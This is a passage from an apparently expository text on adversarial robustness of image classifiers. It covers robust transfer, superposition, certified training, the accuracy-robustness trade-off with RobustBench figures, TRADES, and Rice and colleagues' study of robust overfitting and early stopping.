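To test whether low curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly instead of training on attacked images. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network had a robust error of 63.7%, compared with 56.3% for adversarial training and 100% for normal training. A flatter loss can therefore provide most of the benefit of adversarial training on this network. With a wider network, robust error was 58.6% with the penalty and 54.2% with adversarial training.

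### Transfer to other tasks

The features of a robust network can be useful even when nobody is attacking it. Transfer learning adapts a network trained on a large dataset to a task with less data. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared normally and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 other image classification tasks. They either kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer, or fine-tuned all the weights. The table gives the clean errors on four of the tasks, averaged over ten runs.

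| Task | Fixed network, normal | Fixed network, robust | Fine-tuned, normal | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 39.92% | 18.84% | 13.80% | 10.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.71% | 4.50% | 2.28% | 1.30% |
| Aircraft | 61.48% | 55.76% | 13.81% | 13.74% |
| Pets | 8.08% | 7.92% | 5.57% | 5.64% |

With a fixed network, the robust version did better than the normal one on all 12 tasks, by a median of 2.7 percentage points. With fine-tuning, the median gain was 0.7 points, and the normal network was slightly ahead on two tasks. The robust networks made these gains even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Salman and colleagues mention concurrent work by Francisco Utrera and colleagues that reached similar conclusions.

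The worst-case objective does not imply better transfer, and the largest gains, on CIFAR, may come from the images' low resolution. CIFAR images are tiny and have to be enlarged to ImageNet size, so they lack the fine detail that robust networks do not use. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all 12 tasks to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, transfer performance on the other tasks varied with the training radius much as it did on CIFAR. The comparison also slightly favours robust networks, because they picked the best of several training radii for each task. Gains of a few tenths of a point are therefore weak evidence of better transfer.

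### Superposition

A more recent account concerns how a network stores its features. In many networks, each feature seems to correspond to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with $n$ units can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but it can store more than $n$ features if their directions overlap slightly and few of the features are active at once. Storing features this way is called superposition, and the overlap between features is called interference.

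Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit interference between overlapping features. Suppose 25 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can change each of the 25 by only 0.2, but together these changes move the target by $25 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 1$, as much as using the whole budget on the target directly.

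In experiments on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack mostly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per unit. In the pair of networks compared in detail, the normally trained one had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

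The evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's outputs using a few directions from a large dictionary, on the ImageNet ResNet-18s released by Salman and colleagues. Reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other explanation. But a network that discards fine detail may have less to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap. They acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot say how much of the network's vulnerability is due to superposition.

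Later work supports parts of the account. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts in a setting where superposition can be removed, and lower robust accuracy as superposition increases. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) objects that Gorton and Lewis give no mechanism, and proposes that adversarial training drops non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer features to store. The dropped features had more interference on average than the ones it kept. If this is right, superposition and non-robust features are parts of one explanation, but the proposal comes from a single independent researcher and is two months old.

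### Stable units in certified networks

The bound used in Wong and Kolter's certified training is loose only at uncertain ReLUs, those whose input could change sign within the perturbation radius. Each one can lower the certified margin, so training can raise the margin by moving the unit's input range to one side of zero or by reducing the unit's influence on the logits. Wong and Kolter observed that few units in their certified MNIST network remained uncertain.

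For example, in the two-unit network from the section on certified training, the input to the second unit ranges from −0.3 to 0.9 at a radius of 0.3. The certified margin is −0.05, although the true worst-case margin is 0.10. Lowering the unit's constant from 0 to −0.9 shifts the range to between −1.2 and 0, so the unit is always inactive. The margin is then $x_1 + x_2 + 0.3$ throughout the region, and the certified and true worst-case margins are both 0.40.

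When every unit is stable, the network is linear within the radius. The certified bound on the difference $g = f_y - f_j$ between two logits is then exact:

$$J_j = g(x) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_1$$

This is the formula for a linear classifier. With $k$ uncertain units, the network can have up to $2^k$ linear pieces in the region, so every unit that becomes stable can halve that limit. Adversarial training tends to produce a flatter loss, whereas certified training rewards local linearity through the bound. The network also becomes less flexible, since the second unit in the example no longer contributes anything near this input, and this lost flexibility can reduce accuracy.

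Stability is harder to achieve at larger radii. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, counted uncertain units during training on CIFAR-10 and on synthetic points from two concentric spheres. The number rose with the radius on both datasets, and on the spheres it also rose as the classes moved closer together. They suggest that a boundary needs more linear pieces when it must stay farther from the data or fit through a narrower gap. They could not vary the number of uncertain units alone, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

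## What robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the drop was about eight percentage points in 2017 and is now between one and six, depending on which normally trained network one compares with. Certified training reduces accuracy more, partly because its bounds are loose. Researchers disagree about why accuracy drops. One possibility is that robust training needs more images than it has had, in which case the drop is closely related to overfitting and more data should reverse it. Another is that the worst-case objective itself conflicts with accuracy, which more data can't change.

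### The RobustBench standings

Inventors of a defence often choose the attacks used to test it, which makes published results hard to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every entry and lowers an entry's score if someone finds a stronger attack. According to Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's documentation, the leaderboard excludes defences that give random answers, have zero gradients or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Such defences often obstruct attacks without making the network much more robust.

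The table shows some of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. RobustBench lists accuracies, which are 100% minus the error rates. All the entries are wide residual networks, labelled WRN with their depth and width. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) trained the same network with and without additional photographs. *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024) has the best result without additional images of any kind. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) added images generated by diffusion models to the training data.

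| Training | Network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | WRN-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD, Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WRN-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
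| *Data filtering* | WRN-34-20 | none | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In seven years of work without additional images, robust accuracy rose by 14 points and clean accuracy fell by about one point. Nearly all the recovery in clean accuracy came with additional images, real or generated.

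Bartoldson and colleagues' network still leads the list. A later method, MeanSparse, modified it after training by suppressing small variations in its features. The modified network had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced that to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy.

Another entry, MixedNUTS, combines a robust network with a normally trained one. It has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%, while the best single network trained on the same number of generated images has 93.27% and 71.07%. So even near the top of the list, a model can gain roughly one point of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gives up.

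ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual radius is 4/255. These entries come from the documentation that Ecosyste.ms copied in 2025. They include networks from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) and MIMIR, a method that first trains the network to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
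|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| PGD, Salman and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| PGD, Salman and colleagues | WRN-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* | ConvNeXt-L | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |

Adversarial training reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy by 12.5 points. The newer robust networks are more accurate than a normal ResNet-50, but they are also larger and better designed, so this does not show that robustness no longer reduces accuracy.

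### Which normal network to compare with

The size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench networks with that of several normal ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks were on average 12.0 points below the best normal network, which reaches 99.50%, and 7.6 points below normal networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet the two gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points.

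The figures for similar designs are more useful, since they come closer to isolating the effect of training. But more than half of the CIFAR-10 matches are substitutes, because nobody had published a normal accuracy for the exact design. Bunzel used the much smaller WRN-40-8 as the match for WRN-70-16, a common choice in robust training. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-10 gap was 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each, it was 14.0, although this figure comes from only ten networks.

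These averages include many old networks, so they overstate how much accuracy robust networks lose today. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks were 5.9 points below the best normal one. RobustBench gives a normal WRN-28-10 a clean accuracy of 94.78%, while Bunzel takes 96.0% from the paper that introduced the design. The robust WRN-28-10 from *Better Diffusion Models* therefore loses either 2.3 or 3.6 points, depending on the baseline. Neither baseline was trained on the 20 million generated images used for the robust network, which might have helped normal training too.

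### A case where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues described a distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is random, with mean $\eta$ times the label and variance one.

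Suppose $p = 0.95$, $\eta = 0.1$ and there are 900 weak features. A single weak feature has the right sign 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. But averaging all 900 shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/30, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature alone is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy relies mainly on the weak features.

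An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 can move every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. For label +1, this changes their means from +0.1 to −0.1, and their average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same attack can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack.

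No cleverer combination of the features avoids the loss. Consider an attacked example with label +1 whose strong feature is right. It looks exactly like an unaltered example with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the attacked example right must get the unaltered one wrong. Attacked examples of this kind make up 95% of their class, and their unaltered doubles only 5% of theirs, so each point of clean error can pay for at most $95/5 = 19$ points of robust accuracy. In general,

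$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}$$

A classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. Raising the robust accuracy to 95% requires lowering the clean accuracy to at most 95%.

The proof is correct, but its relevance to photographs depends on how often robust features are wrong. If the strong feature were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could use it alone and be 99.9% accurate, even under attack. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues in the previous section show that photographs contain useful non-robust features, as the model assumes, but not how accurate a classifier could be with robust features alone.

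### TRADES

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES in 2019, starting from a simple way to split robust error. An attack can succeed on an image because the network already gets it wrong, or because the network gets it right but the decision boundary lies within the perturbation radius. So

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

where boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until someone attacks them. In the RobustBench figures, Mądry and colleagues' network has a clean error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. For TRADES, on the same design, the two are 15.1% and 31.8%. It loses about two points of clean accuracy and avoids eleven points of boundary error.

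Zhang and colleagues also gave an example in which clean error and boundary error conflict. The inputs lie on a line divided into intervals of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that matches these labels has no clean error, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its boundary error, and therefore its robust error, is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

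The TRADES objective gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second term, $p_\theta$ stands for the network's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. An attack similar to PGD looks for the change to the image that moves the probabilities furthest.

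For example, suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on an image with two possible classes, and an attack lowers it to 0.6. The first term of the TRADES loss is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23$, and with $\beta = 6$ the total loss is 1.46. PGD training would use only the loss on the attacked image, $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. The divergence does not depend on the label, so it is small whenever the attack barely changes the prediction, even if the prediction is wrong.

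Raising β should increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, and in the original experiments it did. Going from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised robust accuracy under PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%. The result was different with much more data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which of them to relate, on CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% without improving robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which went from 71.2% to 70.7%. This is hard to explain if a fixed conflict in the data determines how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in robustness, although the two experiments also differ in their networks and other training choices.

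### Are the classes far enough apart?

The stripes conflict because examples with different labels lie too close together. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues checked whether this happens in real datasets. On CIFAR-10, the nearest training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Their perturbation regions would overlap only if they were closer than 0.063, twice the usual radius of 8/255.

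A classifier can be right everywhere within the radius of these images, as it can with Wong and Kolter's 12 scattered points. Giving each input the label of the nearest image in the dataset would achieve this, because images with different labels are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Yang and colleagues found the same separation between training and test images, and concluded that current training methods cause the trade-off. They recommended methods that make the network's output change more slowly near the data and that improve generalisation.

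Their classifier is a proof of existence and can't be used in practice, because it needs the labels of the test images. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the training images gets little more than a third of CIFAR-10 test images right.

The argument has another gap, because a separated sample does not imply separated classes. If we draw 50,000 examples from the distribution with 900 weak features, the noise spreads them so widely that the nearest two with different labels will typically be more than 3 apart, far more than twice the radius of 0.2. By Yang and colleagues' test, this dataset has plenty of room for a robust classifier. Yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy above 19% on new examples. The measurement on CIFAR-10 rules out conflicts like the stripes, in which the examples themselves are too close together, but not the kind that Tsipras and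 colleagues described.

### Too few training examples

Aditi Raghunathan, who helped invent the semidefinite certificate, and other colleagues argued in 2020 that robust training can reduce accuracy even when a model could be both accurate and robust. They studied linear regression without noise, in which one set of weights predicts every example perfectly, altered or not. When there are too few data to determine those weights, the learner picks the smallest weights that fit. They proved that adding correctly labelled altered examples can make the chosen weights less accurate.

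Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3$, and the only training example is (1, 1, 0) with the value 3. The smallest weights that fit it are (1.5, 1.5, 0). If we add an altered copy, (1, 0, 1), which has the same true value, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (2, 1, 1). If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ vary independently around zero in the test data with variances of 1, 1 and 0.1, the expected squared error rises from 0.9 to 2.1. Fitting the altered copy correctly makes the weights on $x_2$ and $x_3$ equal, but it moves the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ further from their true values.

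Adding a second training example, (1, 0, 0) with the value 1, reverses the result. Training without the altered copy now gives the weights (1, 2, 0) and an error of 0.4, while training with it gives exactly the right weights and an error of zero. In this setting, robust training hurts accuracy when data are scarce and improves it once there are enough.

Raghunathan and colleagues proposed robust self-training as a remedy. A normally trained network labels many unlabelled images, and robust training then uses both these images and the original data. They proved that this does not increase the clean error for linear regression. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already used the same idea with 500,000 additional images on CIFAR-10, and its WRN-28-10 reached 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy.

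The two networks from *Uncovering the Limits* are easier to compare because they share a design. Additional photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. Normal training would also gain from more photographs, but a network that is already about 95% accurate cannot gain nearly as much, so the gap in clean accuracy must have narrowed, as the explanation from finite data predicts.

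### Excess margins

A distance margin well above $\epsilon$ does not improve robust accuracy at radius $\epsilon$, and it can shrink the region assigned to another class. Suppose a cat lies at 0 on a line, a dog lies at 3, and $\epsilon$ is 1. A boundary anywhere between 1 and 2 protects both. If training pushes the boundary out to 2.5, robust accuracy on the cat does not improve, an attacker can fool the network on the dog, and the network misclassifies any new dog between 2 and 2.5 as a cat.

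Rahul Rade and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli reported that this happens in real networks. They measured how far the boundary lay after adversarial training in directions where small changes fool a normally trained network. The boundary had moved much further than robustness required, and they argued that this reduces accuracy.

Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a third kind of training image. If the attack changes an image by $\delta$, the helper image changes it by $2\delta$, which puts it outside the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. Its label is the class that a normally trained network predicts for the attacked image. This trains the network to keep its prediction within $\epsilon$ and change it further out, which stops the boundary from moving too far.

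RobustBench allows a rough comparison between two papers' results, each obtained with one million generated images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used TRADES without helper images. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) instead changed how training measures robust error.

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
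|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| HAT | PreActResNet-18 | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | WRN-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| HAT | WRN-28-10 | 88.16% | 60.97% |
| *Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* | WRN-28-10 | 88.61% | 61.04% |

HAT recovers 3.3 points of clean accuracy on the small network and keeps its robustness, so at least that much of the accuracy loss was avoidable. On the larger network the gain is below one point, and a method that does not target excess margins does slightly better. Excess margins probably contribute to the loss, but we can't tell from the table how much, because the three methods also differ in training details.

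### Generated images and larger networks

Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images and left the rest of the training unchanged. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
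| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both accuracies rise together through almost the whole table. The first row makes the benefit look larger than it is, because vision transformers do badly on small datasets even in normal training. More surprisingly, the network in the last row was trained without any real photographs, yet it is nearly as good as any other in the table. The generator had learned from the same CIFAR-10 training images, so its pictures contain no new observations of the world. They seem to help by filling the gaps between the photographs with plausible examples, which makes it harder for the network to memorise.

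Model size also matters. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke on how many weights a model needs to fit noisy data without changing abruptly between examples. For $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, it needs on the order of $n \times d$ weights, whereas about $n$ can be enough if abrupt changes are allowed. For the CIFAR-10 training set, where $d$ is 3,072, $n \times d$ is about 154 million. A WRN-34-10 has about 46 million weights and a WRN-70-16 about 267 million. The comparison is only suggestive, because photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways and training on generated images changes $n$.

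Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained many networks, varying the network size and the amount and quality of generated data, then fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict robustness from these quantities. From the formulas, they found that earlier record-holders had divided their computation badly between network size and data. With a better division, they beat the previous record with 20% less training computation, and their largest network reached the 73.71% in the table above.

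The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would keep rising with scale but level off at about 90%, and that getting close to that would take an impractical amount of computation. This is a long extrapolation from networks that reach 74% at most, so the exact ceiling is very uncertain.

Later results fit the prediction of slow gains. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer, trained for 10,000 passes instead of their usual 2,000, reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy. They report an improvement of 3.9 points, but that is over an older record. The gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which they leave out of their comparison, is 1.3 points in robust accuracy and 2.1 in clean accuracy. The transformer was not on the RobustBench list in April 2026, so the accuracy figures are Wu and colleagues' own.

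Robust accuracy on ImageNet can still improve with scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) trained a network with a billion weights on a billion images and reported 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit, compared with 59.68% for the best entry in the ImageNet table above.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy under the same attack would also level off near the 90% ceiling. They attribute the limit to invalid images, which the attack has altered so much that they no longer show their original class. CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that a change of 8/255 in every colour value can make a blurred animal look like a different one.

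If the estimate is right, about 10 of the 26 percentage points that the best network loses under attack are errors that people would make too, and the other 16 or so are a gap between the network and human vision. The split is rough because few people took part and people also misread some unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs.

Invalid images also weaken the argument from separation. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are separated by about 0.21 from those with other labels, but a perturbation of only 0.031 is sometimes enough to produce a picture that people would put in another class. The nearest dog in the dataset can be much further from a cat than the nearest possible picture of a dog. Worst-case training still uses "cat" as the target label for that picture, and RobustBench counts "cat" as correct. For such images the objective does conflict with accuracy, and only a smaller perturbation radius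 or a threat model that excludes changes of class would remove the conflict.

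## Robust overfitting: what Rice, Wong and Kolter measured

Training on additional images recovers much of the accuracy that robust training loses, which suggests that robust networks overfit their training images. Rice and colleagues found more direct evidence by tracking robust error throughout training. A network trained with PGD was most resistant to attacks on new images about halfway through training, then became steadily easier to attack.

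### Definition and size

Robust overfitting means that, as training continues, robust error on test data rises while the worst-case loss on training data keeps falling. A large gap between training and test error does not by itself count as robust overfitting. Normally trained networks also have such a gap, but training them longer seldom makes their test error worse.

The definition uses test error because test loss can be misleading. Lowering the true class's probability on a misclassified image from 0.1 to 0.001 triples its loss, but the image still counts as one mistake. Test loss can therefore rise in normal training even when the number of mistakes does not.

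To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues compared the end of training with its best moment. If $R_t$ is the robust test error after pass $t$ through the data, and $T$ is the last pass, the size of the effect is

$$\text{rise} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=T-4}^{T} R_t \;-\; \min_t R_t$$

The minimum is chosen from many noisy values, so this formula would give a small positive number even without overfitting. On CIFAR-10, however, the robust error varied by only about 0.4 percentage points over the last five passes, far less than the 8.2-point rise.

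### The learning curve on CIFAR-10

The main experiment repeated Mądry and colleagues' PGD training with a radius of 8/255 on a wide residual network. The attack took ten steps of size 2/255 in both training and testing. The learning rate, which sets how far the optimiser moves the weights at each update, started at 0.1. Rice and colleagues divided it by ten after 100 passes through the training data and again after 150, and stopped training after 200.

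Training looked normal until the first learning rate cut. The robust test error then dropped suddenly to 43.2%, but climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

The overfitting did not show in clean error, which fell from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training. Of the 10,000 test images, the final network misclassified about 820 more under attack than the best checkpoint did, but about 50 fewer without an attack. Under the TRADES decomposition of robust error, boundary error rose from 29.3% to 38.0%.

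*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces the same change in individual images by comparing two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of a ResNet-18, one from when it was most robust and one from the end of training. The first checkpoint classified some test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack that the second misclassified under the same attack. The second still classified more than 95% of these images correctly without an attack. Their logit margins mostly stayed positive while their worst-case margins turned negative, so the decision boundary had moved to within the perturbation radius. Results were similar for PGD training and TRADES.

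### Four datasets and two norms

Rice and colleagues found a rise in robust test error on every dataset they tried, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits on the perturbation. They used a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a smaller ResNet-18 for the rest. The table gives clean error at the most robust checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise (points) | Clean error, best to final |
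|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% to 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% to 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% to 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% to 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% to 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% to 39.9% |
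| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% to 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, probably 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% to 63.2% |

On SVHN, the learning rate started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and robust error began to rise before the rate was first cut. With the ℓ2 limit, the error was rising after the ninth epoch. So robust overfitting does not require a sudden cut in the learning rate, and a low rate may be enough.

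The ImageNet rises are the largest, but they are also the weakest evidence. Rice and colleagues took two networks that other researchers had already trained and released, and trained them further at low learning rates. This helped a little at first, lowering the ℓ∞ network's robust error from 66.4% to 62.7% at its best checkpoint. Later both networks got much worse on clean and attacked images alike. Clean error accounts for 13.5 of the 22.8 points in the ℓ∞ result and for 23.1 of the 31.8 points in the ℓ2 result. The ℓ∞ network's clean error also had a standard deviation of 14 points over the last five passes. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, by contrast, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose. Something else may have gone wrong on ImageNet in addition to robust overfitting.

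The radius for the ImageNet ℓ2 result is uncertain because the paper gives three values. The main text has 128/255, the results table has 76/255, and the appendix describes an attack within a radius of 3. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning still has 128/255 in the text and 76/255 in the table.

The figures listed for the released network suggest a radius of 3. MadryLab, the research group that released it, lists a training radius of 3 and robust accuracies of 35.16% at radius 3 and 54.42% at radius 0.5, which correspond to robust errors of 64.8% and 45.6%. A best error of 63.0% is a small improvement on 64.8%, similar to the improvement in the ℓ∞ network. At a radius of 128/255, or about 0.5, the network would have started with an error of about 45.6%, much lower than its supposed best. The table's 76/255 may be missing its last digit, since 765/255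 equals 3.

### Early stopping

If robustness peaks during training, one can save the network after every pass through the training data and keep the most robust copy. This is early stopping, a decades-old method that deep learning researchers had mostly not used. Rice and colleagues used it to re-examine the progress that newer methods had made since 2017.

TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% under the same 20-step attack. With a slightly stronger attack of their own, Rice and colleagues measured 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES. They say both networks are WRN-28-10s, but RobustBench lists the TRADES network as the deeper WRN-34-10. If RobustBench is right, PGD training did as well with a smaller network.

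TRADES had benefited from stopping early. Its published code trains for 76 passes and cuts the learning rate after 75, so training ends almost exactly when robustness peaks. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a 200-pass schedule, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%. (An appendix table gives 45.0% for the best checkpoint, probably because the attack was stronger.) Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over earlier PGD training therefore came from comparing a network saved at peak robustness with one trained past that point.

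The RobustBench figures in the previous section support this under AutoAttack. Early-stopped PGD training is about as robust as TRADES and nine points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' original network. The early-stopped network is twice as wide as the other two, which explains part of its lead over the original. The claim that early stopping could match nearly all recent improvements was reasonable in 2020 but does not extend to the later gains from large amounts of generated data.

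These comparisons are flawed because they use the test images to choose the checkpoint with the lowest test error. To check how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set. They trained a ResNet-18 on the rest and chose the checkpoint that did best on the validation images under attack. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. Early stopping can therefore achieve nearly the same low error using a small validation set instead of the test set.

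### Learning-rate schedules

Because the rise on CIFAR-10 began just after a sudden cut in the learning rate, a gentler schedule might have prevented it. Rice and colleagues tried four alternatives on the ResNet-18:

- many small cuts of 0.01, one every 50 passes, over 500 passes
- a straight-line decrease from 0.1 to 0.01 between passes 100 and 150
- a decrease from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve
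- a cycle in which the rate rises to 0.2 and then falls back to zero

All four runs still overfitted. Their curves were smoother, but they lacked the sudden improvement that follows a sharp cut in the learning rate, so their best checkpoints were less robust than the original schedule's.

Adjusting the original schedule did not help much either. Cutting the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, while a cut to 0.05 gave 49.3%. Moving the first cut to an earlier pass gave errors between 46.9% and 47.4%. Robust error rose after the best checkpoint in all of these runs.

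A short training schedule can hide robust overfitting by ending before robust test error rises. Rice and colleagues also trained with single-step FGSM attacks, using a step small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting. Over 200 passes, robust error fell to a low of 53.7% and ended at 59.8%. A cyclic schedule of only 50 passes finished at 53.2%, without a late rise. With too many passes the cyclic schedule also overfitted, and with too few the network was undertrained, so choosing the schedule's length is a form of early stopping.

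### Network width and double descent

Researchers expect large networks to be safe from overfitting partly because of double descent, in which test error rises with model size and then falls again. Longer training, like greater size, lets a network fit its data more closely, so one might expect it to be harmless too if the network is large enough.

Rice and colleagues tested for double descent by training wide residual networks of depth 28 and many different widths, and they found it. The robust error at the end of training rose with width until a width factor of about 5, then fell. This turning point came well before the networks were large enough to classify every attacked training image correctly, whereas in normal training it usually comes near the size at which a network can fit all its training data.

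However, every width also showed a gap between the best and the final checkpoint. With a width factor of 10, robust error was 43.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.4% at the final one. With a factor of 20, the widest network Rice and colleagues could run, it was 41.8% and 48.8%. Doubling the width lowered the final robust error by 2.6 points, while stopping the narrower network early lowered it by 8.2. Greater width and longer training have opposite effects on robust error, even though both make it easier to fit the training data. They concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena.

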